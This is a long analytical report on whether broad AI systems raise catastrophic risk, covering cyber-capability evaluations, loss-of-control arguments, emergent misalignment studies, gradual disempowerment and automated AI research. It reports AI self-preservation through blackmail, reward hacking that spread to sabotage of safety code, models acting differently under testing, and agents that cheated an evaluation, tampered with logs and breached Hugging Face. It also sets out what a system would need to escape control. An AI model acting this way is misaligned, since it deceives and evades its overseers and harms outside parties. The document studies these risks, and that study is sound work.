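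The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a tougher test because its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Mythos Preview may still save defenders time, because it generally raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and rates the severity of flaws more accurately.

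Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

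As with the freelance projects, one failure can spoil the whole result. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would need a 96.3% chance of succeeding at each one. A model therefore does better on this test if it is reliable at every kind of step in an attack. This is breadth within a single field. The model also needed autonomy, because nobody helped it between steps.

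The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A catastrophic attack would probably involve well-defended targets, so these results fall well short of showing that the model could carry one out.

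### Defenders use the same systems

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. One of them, the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported doing a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks with Mythos Preview and other leading models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic launched an expanded programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its cyber capabilities.

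Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They point out that people once worried fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard way to protect important software. They also expect a difficult transition. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to confirm each one and write a repair. This made repair the bottleneck task, and attackers don't face an equivalent delay.

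Biological defence is likely to be slower still. The AIxBio Global Forum (2025) lists new vaccines and treatments and faster detection of outbreaks as benefits of AI, but also lists a greater risk of deliberate or accidental release. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to each person. Better design tools shorten only part of that process.

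Unlike most narrow tools, a general language model can often detect a harmful purpose and refuse to help, because people make their requests in words. A biological design tool receives only data, which doesn't show why someone wants the result. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but it answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. Refusals protect less reliably when anyone can download the model, since users can retrain it to refuse less.

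Defenders also benefit from having to stop only one step of a project. In the five-step example, the broad assistant raised the attacker's chance of success from 0.24% to 7.8%. A defence that cut the chance of success at a single step from 60% to about 2% would cancel the whole increase. A supplier that checks who is ordering dangerous materials might do this without a broad AI system of its own. The defence works only if the attacker has no way around that step. Software often has many flaws, so an attacker who finds one repaired can look for another.

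## Does breadth make loss of control more likely?

Breadth probably makes loss of control more likely, because a broad system can represent its own situation and act in many different ways, which most narrow tools can't. But to escape control, a broad system would also need enough skill, enough autonomy and a goal that conflicts with what its overseers intend. The evidence so far comes mostly from systems that gained breadth, skill and autonomy together, so the effect of breadth alone is hard to separate.

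### What would a system need to escape control?

People could lose control without any system trying to escape, by gradually handing over decisions they can't take back, which the next section covers. In the more direct scenario, a system evades or overpowers the people in charge of it. To do so, it would have to:

- represent its own situation, including the computers it runs on and the people who can switch it off
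- plan across domains, such as computing, finance and human behaviour
- gain resources, such as money, computing power or access to other machines
- have a goal that its overseers' control gets in the way of.

Here, a system has a goal if it chooses actions by how well they lead to some outcome. AlphaGo has the goal of winning, and it plans many moves ahead. But its input is the arrangement of stones on a board, and its only output is the next move. It searches only positions that legal moves can reach, so it can't represent a person reaching for the off switch, and it has no move that would prevent this. More computing power would help AlphaGo win, but the program can't represent that fact or act on it.

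A Go program that beat AlphaGo every time would be no closer to escaping human control. Training improves its choice among the same moves, and the result of each game depends only on the stones, so the network gets no reward for representing anything else.

A language model learns from text that describes the world the model runs in. To predict security manuals, emails between managers and news about AI companies, it has to represent something about servers, passwords and how people supervise software. Its output is also text, which can be a message to a person or a program for a computer to run.

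| Requirement | Go program | Driverless car better than any human driver | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents its situation and overseers | No | Roads and traffic, but not its developer | In part |
| Plans across domains | No | No | Yes, but unreliably |
| Can gain resources | No | No | If its skills and access allow |
| Has a goal that oversight could obstruct | Winning, but it can't represent the obstruction | Completing trips, with the same limitation | Possibly, depending on its training and instructions |

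### Why would a system resist its overseers?

A system's goals can give it a reason to resist control, but breadth alone does not. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any goal would give a system such a reason. A system can rarely achieve its goal if people switch it off or give it a different one, and more resources usually help, so he expected goal-directed systems to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else.

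In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed a similar list and added the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any final goal, so a very intelligent system wouldn't automatically have humane goals.

Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. He thought that without special precautions it would resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines and copy itself. This is consistent with the argument about AlphaGo, because Omohundro imagined a robot that could reason about the whole world in order to win at chess, whereas real chess programs reason only about chess. A system can therefore be dangerous in this way with a narrow goal, but it needs broad knowledge.

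*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the argument for simplified settings. Suppose a system can reach ten final outcomes, and switching it off leads to only one of them. If its goal ranks the outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that the top-ranked one requires the system to stay on. With 1,000 outcomes, the chance is 99.9%. A broader system can usually bring about more outcomes, so breadth would strengthen the incentive. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they may train a system to prefer stopping when someone tells it to. The proof also assumes that the system always chooses the best action for its goal, and trained models don't always do that.

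Language models have sometimes acted to protect themselves in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. In another version, they asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. All the models were broad and could send emails without approval, so the experiment can't separate the effect of breadth from that of autonomy.

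In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) turned the argument into a list of conditions and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build systems with advanced skills, planning and awareness of their situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
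| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses nearly all its power as a result | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These estimates are one philosopher's judgements. A long list of conditions can also make an outcome look too unlikely, because its author tends to allow some doubt at every step. Breadth matters mainly to the first condition, since real-world planning and situational awareness both require knowledge of many subjects.

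### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to capability level. He thinks systems with only one of these properties are the least problematic, and those with two are more useful but riskier. The table applies his scheme to his own examples and to a future driverless car.

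| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Driverless car better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| Powerful model that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

A self-driving car that made life-or-death decisions without approval, and made them better than any person, would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because its operator could still recall it.

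The example is not entirely clear-cut. Aguirre points out that driving is nominally a narrow task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough, for example to handle a police officer's hand signals or a sofa in the road. If developers supplied that knowledge by building the car's software on a general-purpose model, the software might encode information about far more than traffic, even if the car only ever drove.

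The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre accepts that greatly increasing any one of them tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable model may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. For example, a programmer can take a model that only answers questions and connect it to software that carries out its answers.

Aguirre's scheme classifies systems, but it isn't evidence that the classification predicts loss of control. It also doesn't single out breadth. If danger requires autonomy, generality and intelligence together, removing any one of them would prevent it.

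### Would a few skills be enough?

A system may not need to be close to fully general to escape human control. Carlsmith's first condition requires advanced skill only at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. A system could meet it without being able to teach a class or design a kitchen. The risk depends on whether the system's skills cover the steps of an escape, so the number of tasks it can do may be a poor measure of that risk.

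Very narrow software has already escaped control for a time. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. A design mistake made it spread much faster than he intended, and it disrupted an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected. The program had no representation of its situation and no goal in the sense used here.

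Administrators stopped Morris's program within days because it relied on a few fixed flaws, which they could repair. A program that kept finding new flaws would be much harder to remove, and it would need depth in computer security more than breadth. Air and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models can already carry out parts of this process. But to survive for months, a system would also need to keep its computing power. It might have to pay for servers, deceive the staff who ran them and respond to unfamiliar countermeasures, which require different skills.

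Some breadth therefore seems necessary for a lasting escape, but perhaps much less than AGI requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that systems at the time still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. It was published early in the year, before the Hugging Face incident described below.

### Are broader systems harder to predict?

Burden and Hernández-Orallo think generality both helps and harms safety. It makes safety guarantees slower to construct because there are more tasks to check. If each kind of task needs 1,000 trials, testing a system that does 500 kinds takes 500,000 trials, compared with 1,000 for a tool that does one. The broader system might also combine any of 124,750 pairs of tasks in ways nobody tested.

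But they also think generality makes a system's behaviour easier to predict at a given difficulty. A user who knows that an assistant handles every easy task can rely on it for easy tasks. This predictability comes from a steep agent characteristic curve, which even a chess program can have, and not from covering more kinds of task.

Skill creates a different problem because people cannot fully predict the behaviour of a system that is better than they are. If they could predict everything it would do in a field, they could perform as well as it does. This applies to AlphaGo as well as to language models.

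Aguirre's account of narrow AI explains why AlphaGo's unpredictability is harmless. A chess program's moves may surprise everyone, but the program will only play chess. People can't reliably predict which subjects a general-purpose model's abilities will cover or what kinds of action it will take, let alone the results.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo also measure a system's control over its own behaviour, defined as the maximum possible entropy of the states it visits minus the actual entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the visits are. On a grid of 16 cells, an agent that visits every cell equally often has the maximum entropy of 4 bits and therefore no control. An agent that divides its time equally between four cells has an entropy of 2 bits, which leaves 2 bits of control. Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect an agent with more control to fall into fewer pits on its way to a goal. More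 control helps only if the goal is safe, since a system that reliably pursues a harmful goal is worse than one that pursues it erratically.

Breadth can also make tests less informative. AlphaGo plays the same way whether or not it is being evaluated, but a system that can represent its situation may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did not consider its results for Claude Opus 4.6 reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside tests, because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

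### How narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

The most direct evidence about breadth comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to do one bad thing and it then did others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

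On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were harmful or hostile to people, including some that said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

The flawed code alone did not cause the change. When the researchers trained another copy on the same code, but with users asking for insecure examples for a security class, that copy behaved almost normally. The model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about programming.

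Later studies found the same effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers and users intend. The effect doesn't require a highly capable model, since it appeared even in one with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

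Researchers at OpenAI proposed a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened this pattern, and artificially weakening it made the model behave better. The model had already learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, so fine-tuning may have made one kind of character more likely. That would also help explain why training on about 120 examples of good code was enough to restore normal behaviour.

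These researchers deliberately trained their models on bad examples, but developers could cause similar misbehaviour by accident. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it began to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other situations. Given work on a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did not stop it from cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

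A narrow tool could not show this spread from one task to unrelated ones. Training AlphaFold on wrong protein structures would make it predict wrong structures, but it has no unrelated behaviour for the training to affect. With a general-purpose model, a mistake in training on one task can change how the model acts on all the others. However, hostile answers to questions are very different from an attempt to escape, and the effects of good training can also spread between tasks, which helps the developer.

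### Does control depend on the power people grant?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a highly capable system would necessarily become powerful. They divide intelligence into capability and power in a passage of *AI as Normal Technology* quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Power here means the ability to change the world, and it depends partly on the permissions, machines and money that people provide. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

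They also believe people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. They have ordinary engineering methods in mind, such as giving software only the permissions its task requires, monitoring what it does and installing automatic cut-offs. If these methods work, breadth matters much less, because a model that can discuss any subject but has permission only to read invoices can do little more damage than an invoice scanner.

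Breadth gives companies a reason to grant an AI system more power. Suppose a company has 20 departments, each with its own narrow tool and its own password, and each tool has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one tool fails, but almost no chance that they all do. The company then replaces them with one general agent that has access to every department and a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once. The expected number of departmental failures is still 0.2 a year, but any failure now affects the whole company.

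The company could reduce this danger by running 20 copies of the agent, each with access to one department. But the copies would have the same training, so they might share a fault, and they might act together if they could communicate.

A system that is good at breaking into computers may also obtain access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that good security would prevent this, and that defenders can use AI too. Their position then depends on how well people secure these systems, which an incident at OpenAI tested.

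### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments designed to keep a program away from other machines. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheated results, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

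About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents seem to have aimed mainly to understand the scoring, not to steal the answers. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* notes that the agents compromised part of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

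The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its agents were probably responsible, according to its own report. Hugging Face had meanwhile gone to the FBI without knowing who the attacker was, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). This was not loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down, but for several days it didn't know that they needed to be stopped.

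The harm to Hugging Face depended on what the agents could access. If the sandboxes had worked, the agents could still have cheated but could not have reached another company. OpenAI had also removed some protections for the evaluation. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, sees the incident as more like a leak than a heist, because OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent and ran it without cyber safeguards.

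The attack lasted as long as it did because the agents were autonomous. A person who had to approve each step would probably have noticed that the agents were attacking a real company. But human approval is hardly practical for 1,200 agents working for days, which is part of the reason for using agents.

The role of breadth is harder to establish. The assigned task was narrow, and most of the skill involved was in computer security. But the agents also worked out how an evaluator would judge them, shared information and divided up the work. A fuzzer with the same access and freedom could not have done any of this. A model that knew only about computer security might have managed some of it, since evaluations and scoring software are part of computing.

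Breadth can't explain the timing of the attack, because OpenAI's models had been broad for years. Greater skill, more persistence and a weak sandbox explain it better. Breadth also didn't determine what each agent did. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to a LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

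The investigation leaves important questions open. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and one LessWrong commenter criticised the company for restricting the investigators' access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a fuller inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs taught the agents to behave this way. If they did, the cause would resemble the one in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, where learning to cheat on programming tasks led to deception elsewhere.

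The incident weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control isn't especially hard. They say that AI's risks arise from deploying a system, not developing it, but these agents attacked another company during an internal evaluation. A leading developer failed to contain them, despite having every reason to do so. But the failure supports their view that permissions and monitoring matter more than how intelligent a system is. Recorded Future blames governance for similar reasons, and the Foundation for American Innovation calls the attack a "normal accident", a term for the failures that complex, tightly connected systems tend to produce.

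One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks there might not be another. The incident can be a warning even though better sandboxes could have prevented it. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) argues that every company now needs to rethink how it secures its agents, and most companies have less security expertise than OpenAI.

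## Does automating human work itself raise catastrophic risk?

Automation could raise catastrophic risk even if no AI system tries to escape control. Governments, companies and armies listen to people partly because they need people's work, so people could lose influence as machines take over that work. Automating AI research could also make AI systems more capable faster than people learn to control them. The concern about lost influence rests mostly on argument and historical analogy, whereas AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

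### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its ability to steer society without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
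3. If machines supply the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that AI has made richer, for example, can lobby for laws that make it richer still.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or influence decisions, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

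The argument depends mostly on the second step. For over a century, about 60% of American national output has gone to labour, and consumer spending is now about 70% of output. Companies produce coffee because people want it and earn the money to buy it. If wages shrank to a small share of income, companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments similarly need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI profits would have the same effect as oil.

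In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or government payments but have little say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar path, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford to live. Its diagram shows how the harm could happen, not how likely it is.

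Redistribution would prevent the poverty but might make citizens more dependent on the government. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on it for their living, and it would no longer need revenue from them.

### Coups that need few supporters

People could also lose influence suddenly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators currently need other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of advanced AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup with AI, and think one could succeed even in an established democracy. Their concern is AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks.

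"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" (2025) identifies three ways that AI capable of replacing human workers would increase the risk of a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Someone could make a system secretly loyal to them, and other people could then rely on it. A small group could also have sole access to the most powerful systems, leaving its opponents with nothing comparable.

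Suppose a plot needs ten groups to cooperate, including soldiers, police, telecoms engineers and tax officials, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. A narrow tool that replaces one group raises that chance to 4.0%, but a general system that replaces nine raises it to 70%. In practice the groups would influence each other, since one refusal might encourage more, or fear might make everyone comply.

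A general system also makes a hidden loyalty more dangerous. A plotter has to tamper with ten narrow tools separately if they come from ten suppliers, but tampering with one model may be enough if its copies do all ten jobs.

### Why a narrow tool leaves people with influence

Earlier machines mostly took over specific tasks, such as weaving. A weaver replaced by a loom can no longer stop cloth production by striking, but regains some leverage by becoming a nurse, a clerk or a soldier. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern by competing with people at nearly all mental work.

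To replace the people they would otherwise need, plotters need AI systems that are autonomous as well as broad. If an officer has to approve every strike by an autonomous weapon, for example, the plotters still need that officer. The systems must also do each job well enough to keep the organisation functioning, and jobs such as policing a street require capable robots.

The breadth of AI systems' abilities probably matters less to a coup than to a gradual loss of influence by most people. A coup requires control of a few important roles, and narrow tools such as armed drones and facial recognition software might replace enough of the security forces. Removing most people's economic influence, however, requires machines that can do most jobs.

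### Would laws and institutions protect people?

The law gives people votes and property whether or not anyone needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, for instance, but governments are wary of cutting their pensions. If people own the AI companies, directly or through pension funds, they will also receive the profits to spend as they like.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that these formal powers may survive, but expect them to mean less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Markets might move too quickly for human investors to take part. In both cases people would still have the legal right to decide, but would be approving decisions they could neither check nor replace.

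Past experience can't settle this, because no country has yet been able to do without nearly all of its citizens' labour. Pensioners are supported without working, but they live in countries that depend on other people's work, and many of those workers expect to need a pension themselves. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gains a new source of income. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and staff the state.

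Institutions might also adapt in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But voters, unions and officials would still have considerable power in the early stages, and a slow process would give them years to interrupt it, for example by requiring human approval of important decisions.

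Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to undermine such rules. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster one, and a country that does so may fear falling behind its rivals. They also doubt that one healthy institution would correct another, because the influence institutions have on each other can do harm as well as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape laws and public attitudes.

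This shows only that adaptation could fail. It is well established that people gain political influence when others need their work, but much less certain that votes and property rights would become ineffective without that need.

### Could automated research come first?

AI research is a special case because automating it could speed up the automation of all other work. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes an AI system that can do all the mental work of researchers at a leading AI company. The company could run many copies of it, so research labour would become abundant. If the copies found better ways to train AI, the next system would be a better researcher and could improve its successor in turn.

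Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a system able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. People would have less time to test each system and might understand less about how it was made. If this happened quickly, the danger could arrive while most people still had their jobs.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* describes the common expectation as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes this, and argues partly that research and development (R&D) is worth less than people assume. Epoch estimates that R&D has produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth more.

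Epoch also argues that research requires a broad range of abilities. It judged that a medical scientist could do only six of 14 listed tasks, and only one of the five most important, by abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling samples, using equipment and coordinating people. Epoch expects an AI system that could do all of this to be capable of most other jobs too, so it expects several waves of job losses before AI transforms science or economic growth.

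The first argument is about where AI will create the most value, which is different from what companies will automate first. AI companies know their own research well and have strong reasons to automate it first. The second argument applies better to medicine than to AI research, which people mostly do on computers.

A more serious obstacle for AI research is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch points out that if research effort and experiments substitute for each other no better than labour and capital do in American manufacturing, a feedback loop based on software improvements alone would stop before efficiency rose tenfold. It thinks such a loop is unlikely to run far but can't rule it out, because nobody has a good estimate of how well the two substitute for each other in AI research.

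### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. Its strength is the product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, where efficiency means needing less computing power to train a model of given capability
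- how much effective research effort rises with AI capability
- how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three elasticities is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

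The loop's strength is therefore about 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.6. In a simplified version, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, so the total improvement is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the first. Such a loop can speed up progress considerably, but its total effect is limited because the improvements keep shrinking. If its strength rose above 1, they would grow instead.

The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the loop has already passed. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume,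 each unit of it has achieved less, and the threshold is higher.

They also think the benefit of each extra point of capability has been increasing, so the loop may strengthen. Two of them say in a note published by METR (2026) that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. But the acceleration might be brief, because any part of training that AI couldn't improve would become a bottleneck.

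Breadth matters less for starting this feedback loop in AI research than for spreading its effects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output, and the loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore advance quickly in programming, cyberattacks and other work with easily checked results while most jobs change little. The danger from cyberattacks could then grow without widespread job losses. Dangers that require skill at persuasion or laboratory work would grow more slowly, unless progress carried over to those skills.

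### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

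Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the index from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise is probably too large to be only rating error, but outsiders can't check the exact figures.

The index measures autonomy within one kind of work, so it doesn't show whether Claude has become broader or how much faster research has become. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still contribute little if people did the most important parts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

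OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and choose the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Willison (2026) discusses an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. The chart doesn't measure what researchers get from that use.

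METR measured results more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further 1% taking a person about 16 hours. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The record was already highly optimised, and one contest may not represent AI research as a whole. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that when AI does a large share of the work, research speeds up by an equally large amount.

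A company can also lose oversight before its research is fully automated. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, but passed only about 50 to people. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the company for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

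### Can job losses serve as an early warning?

Job losses are a useful warning of gradual disempowerment, because people keep the influence their work gives them as long as others need that work. Lasting losses across many unrelated occupations, with few new jobs to replace them, would be the most worrying sign. Losses in one occupation would be much weaker evidence, since narrow tools and recessions also cause them.

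Falling wages might be a late warning that people are losing bargaining power. In the simplified economy described earlier, pay rises until machines can do about 91% of tasks and then falls sharply. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar wage curve. Good pay and high employment would show that people still had bargaining power, but not how long they would keep it.

General employment figures are a poor guide to the risk of a coup. Soldiers, police and senior officials are a small share of most workforces, and a government could replace many of them with AI without a noticeable rise in unemployment. It would be more useful to track which military, police and administrative decisions still require several people to agree.

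There is more disagreement about whether job losses would warn of runaway AI research. If Epoch AI is right, large-scale displacement will come first, and public opinion will change well before AI transforms growth. But Claude's reported share of Anthropic's research rose sharply in 2026, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement in American payroll records up to June. AI companies also employ too few researchers for their replacement to affect national employment figures.

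Even the pace of AI progress could be a late signal of self-amplifying improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this process with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. The number is above 1 when improvements amplify each other from one generation of AI to the next. It can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1. Job losses would appear later still, because employers also need time to adopt the new systems.

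A lack of job losses is therefore little reassurance about AI research or coups. Researchers have proposed more direct measures. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

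## Can narrower systems give the benefits with less risk?

Narrower systems can provide many of the benefits of AI with less risk, but every way of restricting breadth has a weakness. Developers can build specialised tools, leave dangerous subjects out of a general model's training data, remove knowledge after training, or limit who may use a capability. Experiments show that a model can lack knowledge of one subject and still perform almost as well on most others. But anyone who can download such a model can often restore the missing knowledge cheaply. Specialised tools also have to compete with general systems that cost less per task.

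### Tools instead of general agents

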